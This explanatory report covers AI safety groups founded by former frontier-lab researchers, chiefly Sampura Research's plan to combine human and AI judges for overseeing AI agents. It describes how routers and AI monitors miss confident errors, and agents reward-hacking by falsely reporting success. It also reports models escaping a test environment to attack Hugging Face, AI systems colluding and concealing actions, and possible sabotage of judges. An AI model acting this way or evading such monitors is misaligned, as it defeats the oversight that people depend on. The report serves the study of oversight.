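# AI safety organisations founded by former frontier-lab researchers, and the evidence that people working with AI can oversee AI models

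## What the bet is, and the ideas needed to judge it

AI oversight means checking whether AI systems behave correctly and safely, and stepping in when they do not. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) do much of this work themselves. Some of their safety researchers have left to found their own organisations, and a few of these organisations are betting that people and AI judging together will catch bad behaviour that either would miss alone. The clearest example is Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind staff started in London in 2026.

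Suppose a voice assistant handles a household's grocery orders. After a routine change to the basket, it twice asks the user to spell out a banking password "for delivery security". The exchange is part of a long record of everything the assistant did, which a person or an AI has to pass or flag. An AI reads it first. The lab asks this AI the same question about the record several times, and it sometimes answers "suspicious" and sometimes "fine", which is a common sign of uncertainty. The lab then sends the record to a person, who has seen this kind of trick before and flags it.

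The grocery assistant is an invented example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study that Sampura led. It illustrates a record that a person should judge. Another invented example is a scheduling agent that moves an outside guest's meeting half an hour earlier than agreed and never tells the guest. The researchers would leave that record to an AI, because finding the fault means checking each action against the instructions, which people without training do unreliably. It is hard to tell such cases apart in advance. When the researchers gave a model these rules of thumb and let it decide who should judge each item, the results were no better than the AI's alone.

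The judge is the person, AI or combination of both that decides whether an AI's answer or action is correct and acceptable. In most experiments the human judge is a rater, someone researchers pay to judge AI outputs and usually recruit through an online platform. The wider field, scalable oversight, covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focused on the difficulty of the work. They considered systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, and noted that no system yet did so broadly. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean just handling a large volume of work. The difference matters because a lab can handle volume by adding cheap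 judges, but that doesn't help with work the judges cannot understand.

### Where judges do their work

Labs use judges in training, in evaluation before release and in monitoring afterwards.

Developers take a model that can already produce fluent text and train it further on judgments of its answers. With human feedback, raters compare answers, and developers turn the raters' preferences into a reward, a score the model is trained to raise. With AI feedback, another model supplies the judgments, though people may still write the principles it applies, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method.

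If the judge is weak at this stage, training reinforces whatever behaviour it mistakenly rewards. Suppose the scheduling agent's judge reads only the summary the agent writes at the end. An agent that admits it failed to reach one guest then scores lower than one that writes "all participants informed" without having tried. After many rounds of this, the model writes that sentence every time. This is called reward hacking, in which the model scores well with its judge without doing what anyone wanted. The scores don't reveal the problem, because they rise as the model learns to mislead the judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) names misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear) as behaviour that unreliable feedback risks rewarding in this way.

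Before release, a lab or an outside tester runs the finished model through a set of tests, and a judge grades what it did. A wrong verdict at this stage distorts the decision about the model but doesn't change the model itself. If the model took thirty dangerous actions and the judge missed ten, the developer sees only twenty and may release the model as a result. Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. A judge too easily satisfied by polished reports will favour whichever version of the model writes the most polished ones, and the developer will mistake this for progress in safety.

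In monitoring, the judge reads the records of agents already at work with customers or inside the lab. OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months and covered tens of millions of records, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 of them set off moderate-severity alerts and went to staff for review, and many of those came from OpenAI employees deliberately provoking misbehaviour. Human reviewers therefore read fewer than one record in ten thousand, all selected by an AI. If the monitor misses a harmful action, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, the action goes ahead and perhaps no one learns of it. Too many false alarms use up the time of the few people who review them.

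### The argument over AI judging AI

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement enters at each of these stages, from preparing the training data to live supervision. They list five weaknesses in that judgement: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ, their attention is limited, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. Limited attention and expertise are good reasons for a lab to hand the judging to an AI. Disagreements about values are harder to settle that way, and much of the argument depends on them.

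Labs have nonetheless moved towards AI judges. Technology companies now use AI to oversee AI "in many cases", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The most obvious reasons are speed and cost. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters checked about 25 single sentences an hour. At that pace, checking ten million records would take 400,000 hours, and an agent's record is much longer than a sentence. AI is often more accurate too. On the same fact-checking task, an AI rater was 87.7% accurate, against 75.1% for the average person and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. (The people had been screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, so the figures are weak evidence about experts.) In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu,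 Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that a model scored about 19 percentage points higher than untrained raters over a broad mixture of tasks. They accept that AI oversight is often more effective, though they want to keep people involved. A defender of AI judges can extend the argument to values by saying that convening a panel of people adds nothing if an AI can accurately predict what they would decide.

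The objectors worry first that an AI judge may have the same blind spots as the AI it judges. Shi and colleagues measured how far judges' errors coincide, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors on exactly the same items. Two models from rival labs, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, scored 0.60 with each other, while pairings of a model with a small group of people scored 0.41. At least on those tasks, a second AI is therefore a less independent check than people are, although 0.41 is still a good deal of overlap. The objectors also expect models to game an AI judge, because training gives a model a vast number of attempts to find out what the judge lets through. Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI would be harder to fool than either alone, because their weaknesses differ. They add that a sufficiently capable AI might deliberately sabotage the judging, and that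 people have long experience of guarding institutions against dishonest people but very little of guarding them against dishonest machines. Their claim about values is stronger. They argue that people are right by definition about what they prefer, and that in a really new situation an AI can learn what people want only by asking them. Rishub Jain, who co-founded Sampura and so has a stake in the answer, is an author of all three studies behind this paragraph and the last. The same studies also report many results that are unfavourable to the bet.

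### What would count as winning

The bet depends on complementarity, which means that people and AI together are more accurate than either is alone. An AI tool can make people much more accurate without meeting this standard. Suppose raters get 70% of items right alone and 80% with the tool. A lab whose AI judge gets 85% right by itself still has no reason to employ them for their accuracy.

Complementarity also requires the two sides to make different mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 records and each get 20 wrong. If they give the same wrong verdicts on the same 20 records, no method of choosing between them can score above 80. If they never get the same record wrong, someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 100. In practice, their mistakes partly overlap, and nobody always knows which of them to believe.

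Researchers can calculate these percentages, and so measure complementarity, only where somebody has already worked out the right answers. Jain and colleagues had high-quality raters label 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate before the experiment, and Shi and colleagues accepted only sets of tasks whose labels were at least 90% accurate. But oversight is most needed for work that nobody can easily check. This problem will probably get worse, since Jain and colleagues expect trustworthy labels to become harder to collect as models improve.

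There are two main ways to try to get complementarity. One is hybridisation, which collects the human and AI judgements separately and then combines them, usually by choosing one for each item. The rule for choosing is called routing. The grocery case used the simplest rule available, which keeps the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and otherwise uses the person's. This works as long as the AI's confidence drops on the items it gets wrong. If the AI is confident but wrong, its verdict stands, and the person who would have caught the mistake never sees the record.

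The other way is assistance, which means showing a rater AI-produced material before the rater decides. This material ranges from a page of search results to a complete verdict with reasons and a confidence figure. Assistance doesn't strictly need a routing rule, since the person still makes the decision, but researchers often use the two together. The danger is over-reliance, where a rater accepts the AI's suggestion when it is wrong and so does worse than without assistance.

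Shi and colleagues describe a small example. A user had asked about studies of the bad effects of music and received two replies that made the same four points. One ended by asking whether these resembled something in a film the user had watched, while the other had a generic introduction and ending. The user preferred the reply that mentioned the film, as did all three raters who judged the pair unaided. Three other raters first saw notes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, including a remark that the film question seemed out of place, and all three chose the generic reply. The remark was reasonable, because the test item left out the earlier conversation, where the film had presumably come up. The unaided raters had not seen that conversation either, and each reported only middling confidence in their choice.

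## Why safety researchers left the labs, and what they founded

Rishub Jain first worked on this problem at Google DeepMind. He had worked on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before joining the lab's safety team in 2023. He and his colleagues found that people and AI together judged better than AI alone, but the gain was small enough to discourage some of his colleagues. Jain thought they had barely started, but his colleagues disagreed, so he left the team and continued the work in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself. He left the company in May 2026.

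Jain left to pursue research that his colleagues no longer thought worth the effort. Most of the departures that made the news in 2026 were instead resignations in protest, though OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers. The protests had started by February, when researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Motives also overlap, as Jain himself took part in a union drive at DeepMind and joined the employees who were warning against military uses of AI.

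### A military contract at Google

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over what Google would let the US military do with its AI. His resignation became public in July 2026, and his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the fullest account of it.

Turner's dispute with Google began in January, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security had shot two people dead and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department. A bigger dispute followed in late February, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and AI surveillance and accept "all lawful use" instead. Anthropic refused, although the Pentagon had threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that would endanger its business with military contractors. Turner expected Google to face the same demand and didn't think the word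 "lawful" gave much protection. He argued that analysing a whole population's data can be legal because surveillance laws predate modern AI, and that building autonomous weapons can be legal too.

He then spent two months trying to change the company's position. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the Google employees' signatures added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on the company.

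Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract terms and a way to enforce them. Under it, the chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, which wanted the deals. Its decisions would be advisory, though it could delay a contract by up to ten days. Any decision by management to overrule it would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says he never received their assessment. In late April, news broke that Google had signed.

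The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes a contract that allows use for any lawful government purpose and doesn't restrict autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner says the contract includes some wording about what the military "should not" do, but that it isn't binding.

Turner's essay also presents Google's side of the argument. According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that the company's principles had not changed and that it needed to work with democratic governments. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner acknowledges that Google's ethics review seems to have stopped the company bidding for a drone contract. But he replies that the 2018 principles listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons, and that Hassabis co-wrote the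 2025 announcement of a version without those prohibitions. He also argues that an executive who takes part in the company's decisions faces the same pressure as a board would and has no duty to disclose anything. This is one participant's account of conversations that most of the others have not described in public, and Turner does not disclose the details of his lunch with Dean.

Multiple other employees have said publicly that they resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean left in August. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but conceded that no public information connects Dean's departure to the deal.

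Turner objected to who gives the orders and what limits they accept. Better oversight of models would not have addressed this, because a model that carries out a lawful military order exactly as instructed can pass every test of whether it behaved as its operator wanted. A human or AI reviewing the model's records has no control over who gives the orders or what limits they accept.

### The resignations over speed

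On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risks of AI over the following days. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from talking up its value (*Scoop*, 2026). He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not a safety researcher.

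Within days, two safety researchers also announced that they had already left their jobs. Joe Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels had worked on safety at DeepMind. Both said they were joining METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that he left in late August and that Coxon's resignation prompted him to write sooner than he had planned.

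Benton argues that each company would lose ground to its competitors by spending more time on safety, so all of them spend too little. Meanwhile, they are racing to build systems that can improve themselves, which could make progress too fast to control. He thinks that holding AI development at its present speed might be enough, and that the technical means to do it can be built. The political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies, which could face antitrust claims if they agreed to slow down together. He doubts that the political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. He therefore wants outside assessors and compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, and he chose his new employer for that reason.

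Engels gave similar reasons. He had worked on alignment stress testing at DeepMind, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. In his announcement, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), he said he had enjoyed the job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought the chance of AI systems doing immense harm within five years was frighteningly high. He pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had colluded with each other, broken into companies, concealed what they had done and manipulated people. The severity of any single case troubled him less than what the cases together suggested about the reliability of increasingly independent systems. At METR he planned to study why attempts to align models fail and whether existing safeguards are good enough. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential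 To Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that a DeepMind colleague, Bilal Chughtai, also resigned and warned that AI might be progressing faster than the research meant to align it.

The incidents are documented, but the probabilities are personal judgements, and people who stayed at the labs hold similar ones. Benton writes that his former manager at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Benton also describes colleagues who feel trapped because they may be taking part in enormous harm, but someone less conscientious would take over their work if they stopped. Because people with similar fears can make opposite decisions, a resignation is poor evidence that the person who left was more worried than the colleagues who stayed.

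In response, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models on the same terms as its own employees, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly made a similar commitment on 12 September.

### OpenAI's safety staff

OpenAI changed its safety teams before the autumn's disputes. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety while the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also closed its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, neither side disputes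 that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a preparedness team.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI had done well by trial and error, but that more capable models make errors too dangerous and the company was rushing from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations, planning slowly and using several layers of backup so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster. One of his examples was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer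 quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

The three people OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The following week they replied with an open letter to the bodies responsible for safety oversight at OpenAI, which Dent (2026) covered in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* on 9 October. By then, several accounts of the firings were circulating, including allegations about a shared board-level memo. The three say OpenAI never raised the memo with them, so they had no chance to respond.

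Korbak, Wang and Balesni respond separately for each person in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact with METR during an inquiry into an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He says he tried to follow the company's policies as they stood at the time. Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information,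 a technology news site.

The researchers dispute what the rules allowed more than what they did. Korbak talked to METR, and Balesni shared documents outside the company. In their letter, they write that close contact with outsiders was essential to building trust during the Hugging Face inquiry. They also describe the investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was writing its policies for it as it went along. If so, OpenAI could find a breach of policy even if the researchers honestly believed they had followed the practice of the time. The letter alone is not enough to judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly, because the researchers are defending themselves and give few details of the messages and documents at issue.

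They have a stronger case about the likely effect. If employees cannot tell which conversations with outside testers might get them fired, they will have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to publish clear rules on working with outside organisations, keep its promise to admit independent evaluators, and stop any development that would make models harder to monitor. The last request matters for human oversight because many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person can read it to find out what the model was trying to do. The researchers say this record is becoming less reliable, and OpenAI's leaders have publicly said much the same.

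### What former lab researchers have founded

Benton and Engels did not start a new organisation. METR already existed, and it is the best-established of the safety organisations that former lab researchers run. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, earlier worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on predicting AI progress. She then went to OpenAI, where she tested models for misaligned behaviour before release and evaluated scalable oversight methods, according to METR's staff page *Beth Barnes*. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems can act on their own or automate AI research, and whether they pursue aims their developers did not intend, according to its job advertisement.

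METR mainly tests other organisations' models. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before releases, and it says that both companies and Google DeepMind credit or endorse its work in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company promises to take as its models become more capable. METR says this in recruitment material, which is good evidence that it deals with all the leading labs but weaker evidence that it changed what they did.

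METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, given as the time a skilled person would need. By 2026 the strongest models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so it began building a harder set. It also started measuring how models tend to behave and how easily people can monitor them. METR describes three months' work on an industry-wide risk assessment programme, for which it collects information and runs tests.

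This programme takes METR beyond testing and towards auditing. Testing covers what a model can do, while auditing also covers whether the company followed its own procedures, which requires access to documents and staff as well as the model. Benton wants to go further, with minimum standards for every company's safety framework and independent assessors who check that the company meets them. So far, METR's access has depended on companies agreeing to give it. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how much a cooperative company can let an outsider see, and the dismissals show how the arrangement can go wrong. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he and his co-authors feared that the company would use their firing as an excuse to restrict METR's work or end it altogether. An outside tester can choose its own staff and publish its own conclusions, but if a lab withdraws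 access, the tester can examine little beyond what the public can use.

Another DeepMind researcher, Geoffrey Irving, left to become a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where he started in April 2024. About two years later he announced that he would leave the institute to set up a nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area. He had not yet described its programme or named any partners. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for the move and calls the institute his favourite job so far. His decision to leave was not a protest, and the new nonprofit is not a judgement on the labs.

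Sampura has a narrower subject. Jain and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, want to build a judge that combines people and AI and compare it publicly with other kinds of judge. They intend it for the companies whose models it would check. METR could use such a judge in its own tests, so the two organisations are potential partners more than rivals. Sampura can do much of its early work with published models and tasks whose answers are already known, whereas METR cannot assess an unreleased model or investigate an incident unless a lab gives it access.

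Former lab staff can also build a competing model, as the founders of Anthropic did after leaving OpenAI. This gives them complete access to the model and control over how they train it. It also exposes them to the pressure Benton describes, and he includes Anthropic among the companies facing it. He thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

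A company founded by people who left a leading lab isn't necessarily a safety company. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is a commercial business with outside investors. Luke Metz left OpenAI to join it in 2024, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and within months had moved to Meta, Axios reported. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that Thinking Machines had lost several prominent employees, some of them to OpenAI, and that several investors were surprised. These moves are evidence of competition for talent, but not of a dispute over safety.

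Researchers also move from outside organisations to the labs. Before Balesni worked at OpenAI, he was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied AI misalignment from 2023, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. A lab that hires an experienced tester gains someone who knows how outside checks work, but the organisation that trained the tester has to find a replacement.

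These cases are enough to compare what different organisations offer and what each needs from the labs, but not to show how often people who leave go on to found something or which approach works best. Researchers who resign in protest usually say so publicly, so they are easier to find than those who leave quietly, who rarely make the news. Many go to a competitor. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Organisations that ran out of money or never got past a first grant are harder still to find because they no longer publish results or advertise jobs, so a list of survivors makes founding a safety organisation look easier than it is. The newest organisations on such a list have also had little time to fail. Sampura, for example, was only months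 old when its founders described their plans to the press.

The phrase "human-AI collaboration" can also make the field look larger than it is, because companies use it to sell coding assistants and office software. Customers judge these products by hours saved or work finished. Oversight should be judged by complementarity, meaning whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Productivity can rise while complementarity falls. For example, a programmer may approve twice as many AI-written changes a day because they have stopped reading them.

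## Sampura Research: its plan, its reasons and its critics

The result that discouraged Jain's colleagues came from the fact-checking experiment, in which people and an AI judged whether single sentences were accurate. Deccan Chronicle describes the experiment as a 2024 paper about identifying vulnerabilities, which makes it sound closer to Sampura's present work than it was. Jain and colleagues published a blog post about the idea on 24 December 2024 and the paper in October 2025.

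By then Jain was running the research as a side project through SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors choose charitable projects to support, he described a team of 25 advisors and mentees looking for better ways to identify harm in conversations with AI. He had put in $2,000 of his own money. About 90% of the autumn's budget went on experiments with people recruited through Prolific, an online platform, and the rest on running AI models. The team was to collect difficult test items, find ways of combining human and AI judgements, and build a rating platform that other researchers could use for free.

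Jain first planned to work independently after DeepMind and mentor newcomers to safety research. He asked Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, for a small grant to cover his expenses, and its staff encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. He then proposed Sampura, which has an $11 million grant and is meant to do roughly the same three jobs as his original project.

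Accounts differ on how many people founded Sampura Research. Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026) names Jain, Joshua Jacob and Alex Adams. Deccan Chronicle refers to Jain and a single co-founder, and says that Jacob was still planning to join in August. Sampura's job advertisement, *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, credits "members of DeepMind's alignment and human data teams" without giving a number. The organisation puts "founding" in the job titles of its early recruits, which may explain some of the confusion. The accounts agree on two founders, Jain and Jacob. According to Goodtech, Jacob ran human data engineering at DeepMind after working at the driverless-car company Waymo. His experience matters to the plan because Sampura needs a reliable supply of human judgements as much as good models.

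### From test items to the labs

The founders gave themselves six months to concentrate on building better judges. They first need test sets with known answers, and they plan to take some items from published research and write others from scratch. Jain's SPAR team made some of its new items by tampering, which presumably means taking a sound record and planting a fault in it. In the scheduling agent's record, for example, a researcher could delete the message telling a guest about the new time. The researcher then knows exactly what is wrong and doesn't have to pay experts to find it. But a planted fault may be easier to spot than one a model produces by itself, especially if the model has learned to get past a judge.

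The SPAR team also wanted tasks on which people and AI each scored below 70%. Difficult tasks leave room for improvement. If a person and an AI each get 30% of items wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 9%, so a perfect way of choosing between them would score 91%. But picking tasks because AI does badly on them makes people look more useful than they would be on a lab's ordinary records. A judge that gains ten points on the difficult set might gain almost nothing in routine monitoring.

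Next, Sampura will publish a leaderboard that compares its hybrid judges with human reviewers and with AI-only judges built on models such as GPT or Gemini. The founders will use the scores to improve their own judges by "hill-climbing", which means making a change, measuring the result and keeping the change if the score goes up.

The founders also want to try learning to defer, in which a system trains on items that both a person and an AI have already judged, then hands over the ones where the person is more likely to be right. A simple router instead asks a person whenever the AI is unsure, even if the person is likely to do worse. The founders will test assistance too. Jain's SPAR team had also worked on dividing a single task between a person and an AI. With a long record of an agent's actions, for example, the AI might check every action against the instructions while the person decides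 whether one unexplained purchase matters. Sampura Research expects fewer than ten people to do all of this and to build the platform that collects the ratings.

Once the judges are good enough, the founders want frontier labs to use them in training, evaluation and monitoring. They may try them first with outside evaluators, which would be easier. An outside tester grades a limited number of runs and can wait a day for a person's answer, whereas a training run may need millions of verdicts quickly. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on the safety of highly general AI and co-wrote the 2024 blog post, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025 that carrying out safety work within a frontier company's competing constraints is harder than deciding what work to do. He urged researchers to produce practical work that companies will actually use. Sampura's founders have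 worked under those constraints, but since leaving DeepMind they have no direct say in what it adopts.

After that, they plan to work on the specification, the statement of what a judge should check for. The founders point out that even a perfect judge can cause reward hacking if its specification is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the scheduling agent's specification requires only that every meeting fit everyone's calendar. A perfect judge would pass the agent that moved the guest's meeting without telling the guest, and training would reward the omission. Sampura therefore intends to move from tasks that end in a verdict to tasks in which people and AI write something together, including specifications.

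The founders also want to build a product that lets ordinary people report when an AI agent is going off course. Unlike raters, users know what they wanted the agent to do. However, they can report only what they notice, and the household in the grocery example might have typed in its banking password without noticing a problem.

In October 2026 Sampura released the study by Shi and colleagues, whose collaborators include researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Harvard and the UK AI Security Institute. The study describes people less favourably than the founders' press interviews might suggest. AI systems are producing longer and more complex work, and Shi and colleagues write that the human at the end of the chain is "fast becoming the weak link", partly because people make mistakes under time pressure. The researchers want to use AI to strengthen human judgement rather than trust human judgement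 as it stands.

### Do people have something to add?

The founders give three reasons for keeping people as part of the judge. They think that people have abilities AI lacks, that people have authority over human values, and that an overseer that is not an AI provides a separate layer of defence.

They expect the difference in abilities to last "for many years to come" and regard it as the easiest improvement to make in AI alignment. Xu and colleagues, including Jain, found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. A router that always chose the correct judgement when the two differed would therefore have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's score. Combining the two sets of judgements added 0.4 points. The raters had no special training, so experts might have added more. Even so, the result is better evidence that people know some things the AI doesn't than that anyone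 can tell when to rely on their judgement.

Evidence from advertising also gives reason for caution. Fortune (2025) reported on a study that seemed to challenge the common belief that a person working with AI always outperforms AI alone, though making advertisements is very different from judging safety.

People will also have less to add as AI improves. If an AI judge is right 95% of the time, adding people can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points, and only if they are right on every item it gets wrong. That could still matter a great deal, since a 5% error rate across ten million records means 500,000 mistakes. But the mistakes become harder to find, because people have to overrule the AI on those items without overruling it on the others. Jacob says Sampura's work is meant for future models, "whether they are a hundred times better or a thousand times better", but its experiments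 so far concern models much closer to human ability. The founders accept that complementarity will be hard to achieve once AI surpasses people.

Jain and colleagues hold that people are right about their own values by definition, so the argument from values doesn't depend on people being more skilled. A reader of the 2024 blog post disagreed, saying that people's introspection and preference judgements can be unreliable. Sophie Bridgers, a co-author, replied that "accuracy" had perhaps been a misleading word. She agreed that people can misjudge their own values, particularly when rushed or lacking relevant experience, but argued that a value is a human value only if people hold it, so people have to remain the source of information about it.

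Bridgers suggested how this might work for a constitution, the written principles that an AI follows. Carefully chosen people would answer questions and discuss them, and an AI would turn their answers into draft principles and show what these meant in particular situations. The people could then object, and the AI could point out where their objections contradicted what they had said earlier. The reader agreed that the information comes from people but doubted that better ways of asking them would be enough, because people are inconsistent and their conclusions change with how an argument is framed or what they have recently read. The reader also argued that an AI could learn to predict a committee's decision, and that once it predicted well enough the committee would not need to meet. Real committees can also be manipulated, perhaps more easily than a prediction inside the AI.

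Bridgers is right that the information has to come from people, but they don't have to judge individual records to provide it. A lab could consult people when it writes the principles, then let an AI apply them. Bridgers's argument therefore supports Sampura's later work on specifications more strongly than its first project. The reader's alternative also has a gap, because someone has to check that the AI's predictions are accurate, and the obvious way is to ask real people from time to time. That would keep people involved, though far fewer than a judge that consults people every day would need.

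### Would people make a judge harder to fool?

The founders describe oversight by trusted people as an "uncorrelated" layer of defence. That word is too strong, because Shi and colleagues found that people's errors partly overlap with a model's.

People can also lose whatever independence they have. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reported that 86% of participants in an Anthropic study followed advice from the company's model Claude, while only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. Some of that advice may have been good, so the 86% doesn't measure how often Claude misled people. The lack of acknowledgement is the bigger problem for oversight, because raters who tell a lab they reached a verdict independently may be sincere but wrong.

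This gives Sampura a reason to collect human verdicts on at least some items before the rater sees any AI material. Sampura also has to know who its raters are, because a rater could paste the record into a chatbot and copy the answer, and the lab would then be paying for a human verdict but getting a second AI one.

Jain told Bloomberg that a model will be "less likely" to learn to evade its judge if developers involve a person from the beginning of training. This is plausible, since a person who recognises a trick can give it a low score before training reinforces it.

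Whether that happens depends on which answers the person sees. Suppose a trick appears in 500 of 10,000 answers, and the AI judge confidently passes all 500. A router that consults people only when the AI is unsure will send them none of these answers. Training would even favour such tricks, because those that leave the AI unsure are the most likely to reach a person. If the lab also sends people a random 1% of all answers, they will see about five of the 500. That could be enough to expose the trick if they recognise it, but people also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit.

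Leaderboard accuracy can neither confirm nor refute Jain's claim about training, because a leaderboard's items stay the same however the judge behaves. To test the claim, researchers would have to train one copy of a model against an AI-only judge and another against a hybrid judge, then ask experts who had no part in the training to count how often each copy cheats. Until someone does this, the claim is a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

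### What critics say about the programme

Sarah Myers West is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. She thinks the industry already relies too heavily on general benchmarks and wants evaluations based on how people actually use AI. She compares this with medicine, where researchers test a drug for a particular illness, dose and kind of patient, and regulators don't declare it safe in general.

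An average score can hide the information a user needs. A judge that is right on 90% of coding records and 60% of health records has the same average as one that scores 75% on both, but a hospital should prefer the second. Sampura can answer part of this objection, since its founders want a varied collection of tasks, and the SPAR project already treated health and computer control as separate domains. Publishing a score for each domain would help hospitals and software companies choose different judges. It would not fully satisfy Myers West, because "health" still covers everything from booking an appointment to advising someone who has taken an overdose.

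The leaderboard also scores people and AI as teams. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues give a reason to do this in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate AI. They argue that tests of what AI can do alone make replacing people an implicit goal, and that researchers should measure how well people and AI perform together. They are concerned with AI's effect on society in general, and give no evidence that teams make better judges.

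Readers who commented on Sampura's announcement raised more technical problems. One doubted that the organisation was doing anything distinctive, since scalable oversight has always been about extending human supervision. The founders point out that, in practice, most researchers use a language model in place of the human judge, partly because it is cheaper and faster and partly because many expect people to matter less as AI improves. This may be harmless in some studies, but it undermines a study of whether people and AI complement each other. A model standing in for a person is likely to miss the same things as the AI judge, so the experiment would show little benefit from combining them even if real people had something to add. Sampura has budgeted for human raters and accepts that its experiments will be slower.

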